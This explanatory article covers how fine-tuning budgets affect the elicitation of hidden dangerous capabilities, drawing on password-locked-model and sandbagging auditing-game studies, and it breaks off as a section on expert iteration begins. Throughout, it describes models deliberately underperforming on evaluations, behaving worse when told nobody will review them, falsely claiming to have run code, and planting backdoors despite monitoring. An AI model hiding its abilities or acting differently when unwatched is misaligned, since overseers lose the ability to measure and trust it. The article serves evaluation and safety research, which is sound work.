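# How fixed fine-tuning budgets limit the detection of dangerous latent capabilities in AI models

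## Why do evaluators fine-tune a model, and what does a fine-tuning budget fix?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or guiding someone through making a weapon. Developers of large language models use the results when deciding whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, and which safeguards to add. The evaluation needs a set of tasks, a way of scoring them, and a procedure for getting the model to perform as well as it can, which evaluators call capability elicitation. Elicitation may involve rewording the prompt, giving the model tools, or fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on the task. Fine-tuning takes computing time and example data, so every evaluator sets limits on it, and a model that fails under one set of limits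 may pass under another.

How much that matters depends on the purpose of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists purposes that include comparing systems, tracking progress, estimating risks and giving assurance that a system is safe. An elicitation procedure that underestimates all systems about equally does little damage to a comparison between them. The error matters more for safety assurance, because a developer who reports that a model failed the dangerous tasks wants to conclude that the model will not cause that kind of harm in use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, name this inference as one of two premises on which safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often rely.

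*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a way to produce an upper bound, a number that the models under test will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Producing that number typically takes four steps.

1. The developer specifies a risk metric, for instance the number of backdoors (deliberate security holes) that a model slips into company code over the course of a deployment.
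2. The developer constructs a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it. For backdoors this could be a set of programming problems in which the model tries to plant one despite monitoring.
3. The developer elicits capabilities, applying a procedure meant to find the highest score the model could reach on the proxy task and tasks like it.
4. The developer extrapolates from the proxy score to a bound on the original risk metric.

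Evaluators want an upper bound and not just a fair estimate because of the last step. If elicitation yields a score of 10% when the model could have reached 60%, the extrapolation starts from 10%, and careful statistics can't correct the error.

Redwood Research distinguishes two ways a model could perform better in real use than in the evaluation. First, people might work on the model harder or more cleverly than the evaluators did. This depends on labour and skill, and a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outclasses the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for. Second, inputs in deployment might unlock performance that did not appear in the evaluation, without anyone trying to unlock it. Comparing the number of evaluators with the number of likely users can't rule this out. Barnett and Thiergart draw the same distinction when they observe that for misuse only the abilities that humans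 can elicit matter, whereas a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

### What prompting misses

The easiest way to find out what a model can do is to prompt it to do a task, but the result depends heavily on how the evaluator sets up the test. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then placed the same model in different scaffolding (the software around a model that feeds it information and acts on its output), and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and some of the improvement came from the scaffolding, but the model's weights were the same in both tests.

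Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* why more prompting is not enough. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but they cannot rule one out with a finite number of queries without further assumptions. Fine-tuning gives the auditor another way to search, and a promising one, because training on a small number of new examples can often restore harmful abilities that developers tried to remove.

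In a recent experiment, fine-tuning revealed hidden behaviours that prompts did not. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, each with a bad habit that appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. One copy left out clear risks, for example, and another gave up before finishing the task. Each had a control without the habit. The researchers tried ten prompt-based attacks, with 100 answers per model for each attack, and the altered models showed the habits no more often than the controls did. They then fine-tuned 5% of each model's weights on blatant examples of the habit. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit then showed it more strongly than its control did. The experiment tested habits rather than abilities,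 since any of the ten models could leave a task unfinished, and the researchers did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. But it showed that two models can look identical under every prompt an auditor tries and still respond differently to the same training, which applies to capabilities too.

It helps to have words for the different ways in which a model can have an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer an informal set, noting that they know of no rigorous account:

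- A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task.
- A model *possesses* a capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable. A prompt that contains a French-English dictionary is not.
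- A capability is *hidden* from someone if a reasonable prompt would elicit it and that person does not know which.

The same capability can be hidden from an outside auditor but visible to the developer. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability covers what a person could exploit by sending prompts, or what a misaligned model could use. As they acknowledge, it deliberately leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning brings out. That may be the right scope for a model that stays on the developer's servers. But if the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning access, users can exploit the abilities that the definition omits.

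The broader term, latent capability, means an ability that a model has but does not show under the evaluator's ordinary prompts. The model may be underperforming on purpose in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, or the ability may stay hidden without any deception. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues mention models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who happened to write in that voice would have underestimated what those models could do.

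### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts them further by training the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An evaluator therefore needs a source of good answers for SFT, but only a way to recognise them for RL.

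Both proceed in steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how the weights should change to do better on that batch, and changes them once. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. With 5,000 examples, a batch size of 8 makes an epoch of 625 steps, and a batch size of 64 makes one of about 78. The rule for a single step is

$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{update direction},$$

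or in symbols $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t u_t$, where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights before step $t$. In the simplest method the update direction $u_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the batch rises fastest, and the minus sign turns it into a direction in which the error falls. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the weights move along it. It carries the subscript $t$ because most runs change it as they go, according to a schedule: it may climb from zero over the first steps (warm-up) and then shrink towards zero along a cosine curve.

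Most modern training replaces the raw gradient with a steadier update. In Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), the update direction for each weight is a running average of its recent gradients divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. Multiplying every gradient by a thousand scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the step stays the same size. The learning rate is therefore a rough measure of how far each weight moves per step.

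An evaluator also chooses which weights to train. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices. It adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix $W$, so the model computes with $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor), and training updates only $A$ and $B$. The number of columns in $B$, called the rank, limits how complex a change $BA$ can make to $W$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

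### What the budget fixes

A fine-tuning budget limits an elicitation run's learning rate and schedule, number of steps, batch size, number of distinct examples, which weights are trained, and how many configurations are tried. Hours of computing alone don't specify most of these limits, because two runs that use the same number of hours can differ in all of them.

The learning rate is the easiest setting to get wrong because no single value suits all methods. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, of the AI infrastructure company Baseten, trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four customers' datasets, varying one choice at a time (*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). The best rate for LoRA was 0.001 at every size, while the best rate for full fine-tuning was near 0.00003, about 33 times lower. Variants of LoRA also need different rates. *Learning Rate Matters*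 (2026) reports that they peak at nearly the same score when each has its own tuned rate, but that one of them needs a rate more than ten times lower than ordinary LoRA does. Comparing the variants at one fixed rate would therefore make a poorly tuned one look like a worse method.

Good learning rates also don't transfer reliably between tasks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment on sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, in which the researchers fixed the learning rates in advance. For LoRA on a text-classification model, they used a rate of 0.0002 when the best was 0.00005, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The rate for full fine-tuning was also off by a factor of four, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The best LoRA rate here is a twentieth of the one that O'Neill and colleagues found, though the models and tasks differ so much that the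 two results don't contradict each other. Together, they make it hard to defend a default rate that nobody has checked on the task at hand.

The number of training steps depends on the batch size, the number of examples and the number of epochs. With the data and epochs held fixed, a smaller batch means more steps, and in the Baseten runs it also meant a lower final error. Taking more steps on the same examples differs from adding new ones. O'Neill and colleagues found that fresh examples kept lowering the error on held-out data, whereas repeated passes over the old ones stopped helping after about two epochs. In elicitation, more repetition can help. Greenblatt and colleagues, who used between one and several hundred examples, report that many epochs worked best, and they tried up to 1,024 passes over a single example. Two epochs over 5,000 examples already make 10,000 presentations, so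 both recommendations may be sound for the datasets they came from.

The share of weights trained can decide the outcome by itself. In experiments by Kane and colleagues, training too few weights taught the models nothing, and training too many erased the difference between models that had a habit and those that did not. The useful range was 3 to 25%. One of their tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. Training 5% of the LoRA weights gave 0.64 of the score on this behaviour that training all of them gave. For lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that earlier searches had not found in the model, the fraction was 0.00. The model learned all three behaviours when all the LoRA weights were trained. The choice of where LoRA attaches its matrices can also affect the outcome. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs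 Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) varies the rank (16 or 64) and the layers (two types of attention matrix, or every linear layer) and stresses that results vary widely with the set-up.

The number of configurations tried tends to drop out of published accounts altogether, and its effect is simple to compute. Suppose one configuration in ten would bring out the ability in question, and the evaluator picks configurations at random. A single try finds it 10% of the time, five tries find it with probability $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, and twenty tries with probability 88%. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, built a reporting method on this reasoning. If $V$ is the score of one random configuration, the chance that the best of $n$ scores stays at or below $v$ is

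$$P(\max \le v) = P(V \le v)^n,$$

and from this follows the expected best score as a function of $n$. The ranking of two methods can reverse along that curve. On a task of labelling the sentiment of film reviews, a simple logistic regression beat a neural network when the researcher could afford fewer than ten configurations, and lost to it with more.

From the scores of $B$ runs, the method can only estimate what a smaller search would have found. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares three estimators for this purpose, and the unbiased one is also the noisiest. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about configurations beyond those they ran, but an evaluator worried about a capability that has not shown up yet needs to know what untried configurations would show.

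### How far a run can move the weights

Learning rate and steps can be combined into one rough number. Adding up the update rule over a run of $T$ steps gives the total change in the weights, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t \, \lVert u_t \rVert.$$

Fine-tuning can move the weights no farther from where they started than the sum, over all steps, of the learning rate times the update size. Kingma and Ba show that Adam's update for any single weight is roughly at most 1 before it is multiplied by the learning rate, so no weight should move much farther than the sum of the learning rates, $\sum_t \eta_t$.

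A run of 500 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.00001 has a summed learning rate of 0.005. A run of 3,000 steps at 0.0001 has a summed learning rate of 0.3, sixty times as much. If an evaluator used the shorter run and found nothing, any model with a weight more than 0.005 from its original value was more or less out of reach, whatever the training data contained.

The schedule and batch size also affect the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. A cosine schedule that falls from its peak to zero averages half the peak rate, so it gives half the total of a constant rate at the peak. In the set-up of O'Neill and colleagues, one epoch of 5,000 examples at a peak rate of 0.001 gives a total of about 0.31 with batches of 8, and about 0.04 with batches of 64. Raising the batch size this much to use the hardware better, without changing anything else, therefore cuts the reach of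 the run by a factor of eight.

The bound needs some qualifications. Kingma and Ba's bound allows a larger step, about 3.2 times the learning rate at Adam's default settings, when a weight's gradient has been zero at every previous step. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) derives a limit on the largest change to any weight per unit of learning rate, which holds only for some choices of Adam's two averaging constants. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, adds a separate term. Under LoRA, the sum limits the movement of $A$ and $B$ rather than that of the full matrix, so a LoRA run and a full fine-tuning run with equal sums do not have the same limit on how far the full matrix can move.

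More important, the sum limits how far the weights can move but does not measure progress. Updates that reverse each other add to the sum but leave the weights where they were. Weights can also move a long way without improving performance on the task. O'Neill and colleagues replaced the cosine schedule with a constant learning rate, which roughly doubles the sum. The constant schedule gave lower error in all six comparisons at a rate of 0.0001, which was too low, and higher error in all six at 0.001, which was already right. A small sum does keep the weights close to their starting point, which is why theorists compare early stopping (ending training before the training loss has reached its minimum) with L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared distance of the weights from a reference point.

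### What a success shows and what a failure shows

When a fine-tuned model performs the dangerous task, the evaluator learns that anyone with the same budget, access and data can reach the capability. A failure shows only that this procedure did not reach it. Barnett and Thiergart make the general point that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a system can do but cannot establish upper bounds, because no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation was optimal. In October 2026, Mahran called this point a commonplace in *What Lies Beyond Perception*.

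When fine-tuning succeeds in eliciting an ability, it shows that the fine-tuned model has the ability, but not whether the original model already had it or acquired it from the training examples. In Mahran's formal theory of what tests can certify, a fine-tuned model even counts as a different agent from the original. The distinction hardly matters for a developer about to publish the weights, since users can repeat the training, but it matters a great deal if the worry is that the original model might use the ability on its own.

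One might hope that a larger budget at least moves in a reliable direction, and in one sense it does. Write $s(c)$ for the true score that configuration $c$ leads to and $C(B)$ for all the configurations that fit within budget $B$. The best score available is

$$F(B) = \max_{c \in C(B)} s(c).$$

If $B'$ is a larger budget than $B$, everything that fits within $B$ also fits within $B'$, so $F(B') \ge F(B)$. The best score over all procedures within a budget cannot fall as the budget grows. (The best *measured* score also rises through luck, because the highest of many noisy results overstates the typical one, so a careful evaluator confirms the winner on fresh tasks.)

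The score of a single run has no such guarantee. In the Baseten experiments, runs at a constant learning rate of 0.003 ended far worse than their own best checkpoint, the copy of the weights that performed best among those saved during training. RL can fail more visibly. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes RL runs with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0001 that rewarded the answer most of the model's attempts agreed on. After three rounds of training, the model repeated itself endlessly with every random seed. The paper does not say whether the learning rate or the reward was the cause, because the researchers did not vary the learning rate and the model was still intact after two updates with one of the seeds. In either case, a model that repeats itself endlessly fails the dangerous tasks, and evaluators would be wrong to take that failure as a sign of safety.

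An evaluator who moves from 500 fine-tuning steps to 3,000 has enlarged the budget only if they still consider the 500-step result when choosing the best score. If they test only the final weights of the longer run, they are using a different procedure, and the score may rise or fall.

The asymmetry also affects how an evaluator should spend money. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that large samples of tasks measure average performance, while finding the upper limit of what a system can do takes work on each task that is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. A benchmark with a thousand items and one standard configuration gives a precise average for that configuration but doesn't establish the system's upper limit.

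Fine-tuning therefore gives evaluators a lower bound on capability when they want an upper one. An essay from Redwood Research sets out three conditions that must hold for it to provide an upper bound. The evaluator trains the model on one set of tasks and tests it on another. First, a model that underperforms on the test tasks must be likely to underperform on the training tasks too. Second, the training signal must penalise the underperformance, which it will not do if the human examples are worse than what the model could produce. Third, the training must remove the underperformance. The budget mainly affects this third condition. One argument that a small budget will often be enough is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, which a model may learn from few examples, much as developers have seen refusals disappear after training on very few. But the essay lists several ways the training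 could fall short, most plainly that good demonstrations are expensive and a handful may not be enough.

Its author considers the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and that seems right. Evaluators can't work out from arguments about simple rules whether 500 steps are enough. To find out, they need a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

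## How much training reveals a capability that was hidden on purpose?

A password-locked model begins as an ordinary open model that can already do some task, such as writing short programs. Greenblatt and colleagues use three steps to turn it into a model that hides this ability.

1. They fine-tune one copy of the model to do the task as well as it can. This copy writes the strong answers.
2. They train a much smaller model to imitate the strong answers. It learns to answer in the right form but usually gets the problem wrong. This model writes the weak answers.
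3. They return to the original model and train it on both sets of answers. Each problem appears once with a password before and after it, followed by a strong answer, and once without the password, followed by a weak answer.

The finished model solves problems well when the prompt contains the password and otherwise answers like the small model. The default password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", gives no help in solving the problem. Four fifths of the weak examples have a decoy in its place, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so the model has to learn the password itself rather than react to any odd sentence around the problem. The second step represents a real evaluator's usual ability to get the model to at least attempt the task. Without this step, the small model often made no meaningful attempt.

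The password lets the experimenters measure what was hidden. Suppose a locked model solves 10% of the test problems without its password and 50% with it. Someone who doesn't know the password fine-tunes the model and gets it to 40%. The share of the hidden performance that this procedure recovered is

$$\frac{40 - 10}{50 - 10} = 0.75.$$

An evaluator who elicits a score of 40% from an ordinary model cannot tell whether the model could score ten points higher or fifty. When a model is locked with a password, its score with the password is the ceiling, so evaluators can compare elicitation methods by how close they come to it.

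### How few demonstrations were enough

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four tasks. They used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, 3,726 exercises in explaining what is wrong with a program, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The locked models had 7 billion weights and came from DeepSeek for the first three tasks and from Mistral for MMLU. The weak answers came from Pythia, an older family of open models.

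They then tried to unlock the models with SFT on problems held out from the locking data. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for programming and mathematics, because a real evaluator would not have the strong answers from the locking stage. They used reference explanations for the critiques and the answer key for MMLU.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because an MMLU answer is only a choice among options, whereas a full solution carries more information and is harder to memorise. The MMLU prompt also contained one correctly answered question, but locking had trained the model to do badly despite it, so the example in the prompt did not remove the lock as training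 on correct examples did.

The critiques improved quickly but stopped well short of the ceiling, probably because the strong answers for this task came from a model trained further with reinforcement learning, whose critiques had become better than the reference explanations. When the researchers used that model's critiques as demonstrations, the score nearly reached the ceiling. So the quality of the demonstrations can limit the result even when the amount of training does not.

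The same effect was clearer with poor demonstrations. After training on answers from Llama-7B, a weak early open model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their ceilings, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a conclusion Anthropic drew about Claude 3. Anthropic tested that model for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

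Unlocking also spread between subjects. Training on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others, and a model locked on both programming and mathematics improved on both after training on either. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the spread varied by subject.

All these locks may have been easy to remove because earlier work had found that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which should be easy to reverse. To test this, the researchers trained small models of 18 million weights on the artificial task of applying a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task first and were then locked through fine-tuning, while others learned the locked behaviour from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as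 much data to unlock to the same extent. Among the models locked by fine-tuning, those locked with more data were also harder to unlock.

All of them eventually unlocked, and the number of demonstrations stayed small. But the factor of two to four comes from tiny models on a toy task, and the researchers lacked the computing power to lock a realistic model from scratch. For an evaluator, the finding that a lock's depth changes the budget needed to open it matters more than the exact multiplier.

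### How much training one demonstration meant

"One demonstration is enough" sounds like a statement about a very small budget. But these are the runs that made up to 1,024 passes over a single example. For $k$ demonstrations, with $k$ below 256, Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of epochs from

$$\frac{256}{k}, \quad \frac{512}{k}, \quad \frac{1024}{k}.$$

With fewer than 256 demonstrations, the number of epochs rose as the number of demonstrations fell, so the model always saw 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats. With four demonstrations, for example, the choice was between 64, 128 and 256 epochs. With 256 or more demonstrations, the choice was between one, two and four epochs, so a run on 512 demonstrations showed the model 512, 1,024 or 2,048 examples.

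Going from one demonstration to 512 therefore increased the variety of the data 512 times but only doubled the options for how much training the model got. The published curves plot the score against the number of demonstrations, and the amount of training hardly changes along them, so they don't show the effect of a larger training budget. An evaluator who read only the headline result might train on one good demonstration for the customary three epochs. That would give the model three presentations, less than an eightieth of the shortest run in the study, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it would work.

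Each training step was small, with a learning rate of 0.0000015 for the three tasks with long answers and 0.00000015 for MMLU. The researchers trained all the weights with Lion, an optimiser in which the learning rate largely sets how far each weight moves per step, much as in Adam. Even if each presentation of an example were a separate step, 1,024 steps at the higher rate would give a summed learning rate of about 0.0015, and batching several examples together would make the sum smaller. For comparison, 500 steps at 0.00001 give 0.005. So the locked models recovered most of their performance after many passes over very little data, and their weights barely moved.

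The learning rates also complicate the comparison between tasks. MMLU was the only task that needed hundreds of demonstrations, and its learning rate was ten times lower than the other tasks'. Greenblatt and colleagues think it needed more demonstrations because its answers are short, and they may well be right. But the lower rate could also be the reason, since training on a few MMLU questions could move the model's weights at most a tenth as far as training on a few programming problems. The experiments do not separate the two explanations, so it is unclear whether ten MMLU questions would have been enough at the higher rate.

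In mathematics, unlocking the model with a few demonstrations took far less training than locking it. Locking used about 5,000 problems, each with a strong and a weak answer, for eight epochs, or about 80,000 presentations. Unlocking took at most 1,024 presentations at the same learning rate, roughly one for every eighty used in locking. The difference makes sense because half of the locking examples taught the model to give strong answers when it saw the password, and elicitation only had to make it give them without the password.

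For each task and number of demonstrations, the researchers tried three numbers of epochs and kept the one with the highest correctness on the test problems, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Luck probably added little to the scores, because the test sets were large and there were only three options. More importantly, each reported result is the best of three amounts of training, so anyone repeating the procedure would need to try all three. A real evaluator can do this, since they can score the test tasks without knowing the ceiling, but it requires extra evaluations. In this study an SFT run took about an hour on a single H100 graphics processor, so trying three lengths took little compute.

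Training can also weaken a lock without any good answers in the data. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on a few of the *weak* answers, which should have taught them nothing. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, most of all in runs with four times as many epochs as they used for good demonstrations. They call this a spurious effect and estimate that it explains only a small part of their main results. It did not appear in the toy models locked from scratch, although that finding is preliminary. Some of the gain from a long run on a locked model may therefore come from weakening the lock rather than from the demonstrations, and a naturally hidden ability may have no such lock to weaken.

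### Auditors who don't know which models are locked

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but an auditor has to work out whether a low score reflects a hidden ability or a missing one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project involving researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well people can do this. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which of them were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and on which tasks. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or higher for each locked model and at 50% or lower for each harmless one.

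| Model | What the red team did | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on a broad range of tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

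Cedar and Oak both came from Llama-3.3-70B and had learned to imitate its much smaller relative, Llama-3.1-8B. They made the kinds of mistakes a weak model really makes, so their transcripts contained few clues. Cedar's password was a string of reserved symbols that Llama-3.3-70B had never used in training. Oak's password was the indentation in the description of its tools. It did badly with the usual four spaces and recovered with two.

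In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly, suspected all three harmless ones, and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. (The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the probabilities may overstate how sure they were.)

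In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could train on a small number of demonstrations. They used only one per task, hoping that this would raise the scores of harmless models less than training on more would. For each task they looked for a question that Claude Opus 4 reliably solved and the model under test reliably failed. They trained the model on Claude's solution for 64 epochs (64 steps, given one example and an effective batch size of one). They tested copies of the model saved after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 epochs and kept the best.

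The researchers adjusted the learning rate by hand for each model so that the model reached full accuracy on its training question about halfway through the run. The rates ranged from 0.00012 to 0.00048, with 0.0004 for Cedar and Oak. This is a sensible way to set a budget when nobody knows the ceiling, because accuracy on the training question shows whether the run has had any effect. It can't show that the lock has gone, though, since a model may have memorised one solution.

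At a constant learning rate of 0.0004, 64 steps have a summed learning rate of about 0.026. This is about 17 times the upper limit for the longest single-demonstration run by Greenblatt and colleagues, with a sixteenth as many presentations of the demonstration. The comparison is rough because the optimisers may differ, but it shows that describing a method as training on "one demonstration" leaves the amount of training largely unspecified. Both teams' methods fit that description, though one used many tiny steps and the other used fewer, larger ones.

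The single demonstration recovered everything the locks had hidden. These are the scores on the tasks where a password made a difference:

| Model and task | Before training | With the password | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, programming (BigCodeBench) | 44% | 48% | 53% |
| Cedar, hacking exercises (Intercode CTF) | 31% | 58% | 59% |
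| Cedar, expert science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Oak, hacking exercises (Intercode CTF) | 28% | 41% | 64% |

Every score ended above the password score. Oak is the most striking case, gaining 36 points when the password accounted for only 13. The original Llama-3.3-70B scores 56% on the same exercises, so the red team's training seems to have done some damage that the password did not undo. A ceiling is the score under one particular prompt, and it can be lower than what the model can do. If the blue team had treated the password score as the model's full capability, they would have measured more than 100% recovery.

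Oak's result comes from an analysis after the game. During the game, the blue team ran out of time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, including the hacking exercises. They trained Oak on reasoning and programming questions instead and saw no improvement in hacking. This made their judgement of Oak worse, because they lowered their probability that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%.

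The later analysis confirmed that training on other tasks would not have caught it. One reasoning demonstration raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score, whereas a demonstration from the science questions added 17 points to Cedar's hacking score and 41 to its tic-tac-toe score. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject could restore performance in others, but their models, like Cedar, were underperforming on the problems used for elicitation, so the training had something to correct. Oak was already performing at or near its best on everything the blue team trained it on. It therefore fails Redwood Research's first condition for an upper bound, that a model which underperforms on the test tasks should also underperform on the training tasks.

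More training did not make up for unsuitable data either. The blue team also tried training the models to comply with harmful requests. This method had unlocked sandbagging models in earlier experiments, though those often used data closer to the evaluation tasks. The team trained for about 1,000 steps, on about 4,000 examples in batches of four, at learning rates up to 0.0001. The summed learning rate could therefore reach 0.1, about four times that of the successful 64-step runs on one demonstration. Refusals almost disappeared, but no locked model improved, and scores on most tasks fell. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more here than any other limit in the fine-tuning budget.

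Harmless models sometimes improved as well. After one demonstration, Baobab rose from 55% to 65% on the science questions, and an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61% to 71% on reasoning. In tic-tac-toe, Maple rose from 5% to 59% and Baobab from 28% to 98%, but the opponent always plays the same way, so a model can win by copying the moves in the demonstration. These gains kept the blue team suspicious of Baobab, and they show that a large improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Whether such a gain reveals an ability or teaches one is a separate problem. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and for now they recommend that developers train on the evaluation task itself, whatever they suspect about the model.

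### Abilities that nobody locked

The experiments are good evidence that a modest amount of fine-tuning on correct demonstrations restores a capability hidden behind a password, provided the demonstrations come from the locked task. It is much less clear how far this applies to other hidden capabilities, and the researchers are cautious about it.

The locking procedure makes the hidden ability easier to recover, because the strong answers in the locking data reinforce the ability shortly before anyone tries to elicit it, and because the lock is a simple rule with a single condition. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that an ability may be less prominent in a real model, which could mean many more demonstrations are needed, and that it may depend on the context in far more complicated ways. They therefore consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary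 elicitation failures, where an evaluator has just not found the right approach. They also did not try to model a developer who takes active measures against fine-tuning.

Taylor and colleagues add that a model that underperforms strategically, without being trained to, might adapt to attempts at elicitation. It could also be easier to detect, because it might have to reason about when to fail in text that an auditor can read, whereas Cedar and Oak learned this directly in training. Their study had ten models, including five from a practice game, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often the method would succeed.

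Researchers know of only a few natural cases in which elicitation failed to reveal an ability that nobody had locked. In one, how much chess ability GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, showed depended on the format of the fine-tuning data. If this holds more widely, an evaluator working within a fixed budget can use a generous learning rate and step count and still miss an ability because the training examples are in an unhelpful format.

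The locked models give no reason to expect such a problem, but their tests were easier in this respect. In one variation, Greenblatt and colleagues used language and notation in place of a password. The model did well on mathematics in English and badly on the same problems in Spanish with plain-text formulas. Training on a few correct Spanish solutions unlocked it. But those solutions had exactly the form that the test required, and an evaluator looking for an unknown ability can't be sure that their training examples will. Such details can matter a lot. Oak failed the hacking exercises mostly because it wrote its tool calls in a format that the software could not read, and the red team noted that software that accepted more formats might have closed the gap without any training.

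*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes password-locked models as easy to elicit by further training, and argues that success on an easy model is weak evidence of success on a harder one. Researchers who know an elicitation protocol in advance can build test models that withstand it. A password-locked model is therefore useful as a positive control mainly when elicitation fails. If an evaluator's budget is not enough to recover a capability behind a simple password lock, the budget is too small or the examples are wrong, and a negative result obtained with it deserves little trust. If elicitation succeeds, the budget has met a minimum standard.

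Finally, the successes depended on good answers to train on. GPT-4 wrote solutions for models with 7 billion weights, and Claude Opus 4 wrote them for Cedar and Oak. Developers testing the strongest existing model have no stronger model to write answers, and human experts may not be able to demonstrate the ability in question. If developers use weaker demonstrations, training may stall below the model's full ability, as it did in the runs on Llama-7B's answers.

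## What happens when the evaluator has no correct demonstrations?

Demonstrations are hardest to get for the abilities that would worry an evaluator most. If a model might find an attack that no expert has thought of, no expert can write the example answers for SFT. But people can often check an answer they could not have produced. A security team that doesn't know how to break into a program can still run a proposed exploit and see whether it works.

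Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to check whether answers are correct. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore used it to test how much of a locked ability they could recover without good answers to imitate. Without the password, their models performed about as badly as the weak model they had been trained to copy. During RL, each answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not.

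### Training on graded answers

Expert iteration is SFT on the best of the model's own answers. In these experiments, a round had three steps.

1. The model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems.
2. The researchers graded all 640 answers and kept the best 64, choosing at random among equal scores.
3. They fine-tuned the model on those 64 answers, and the updated model wrote the answers for the next round.

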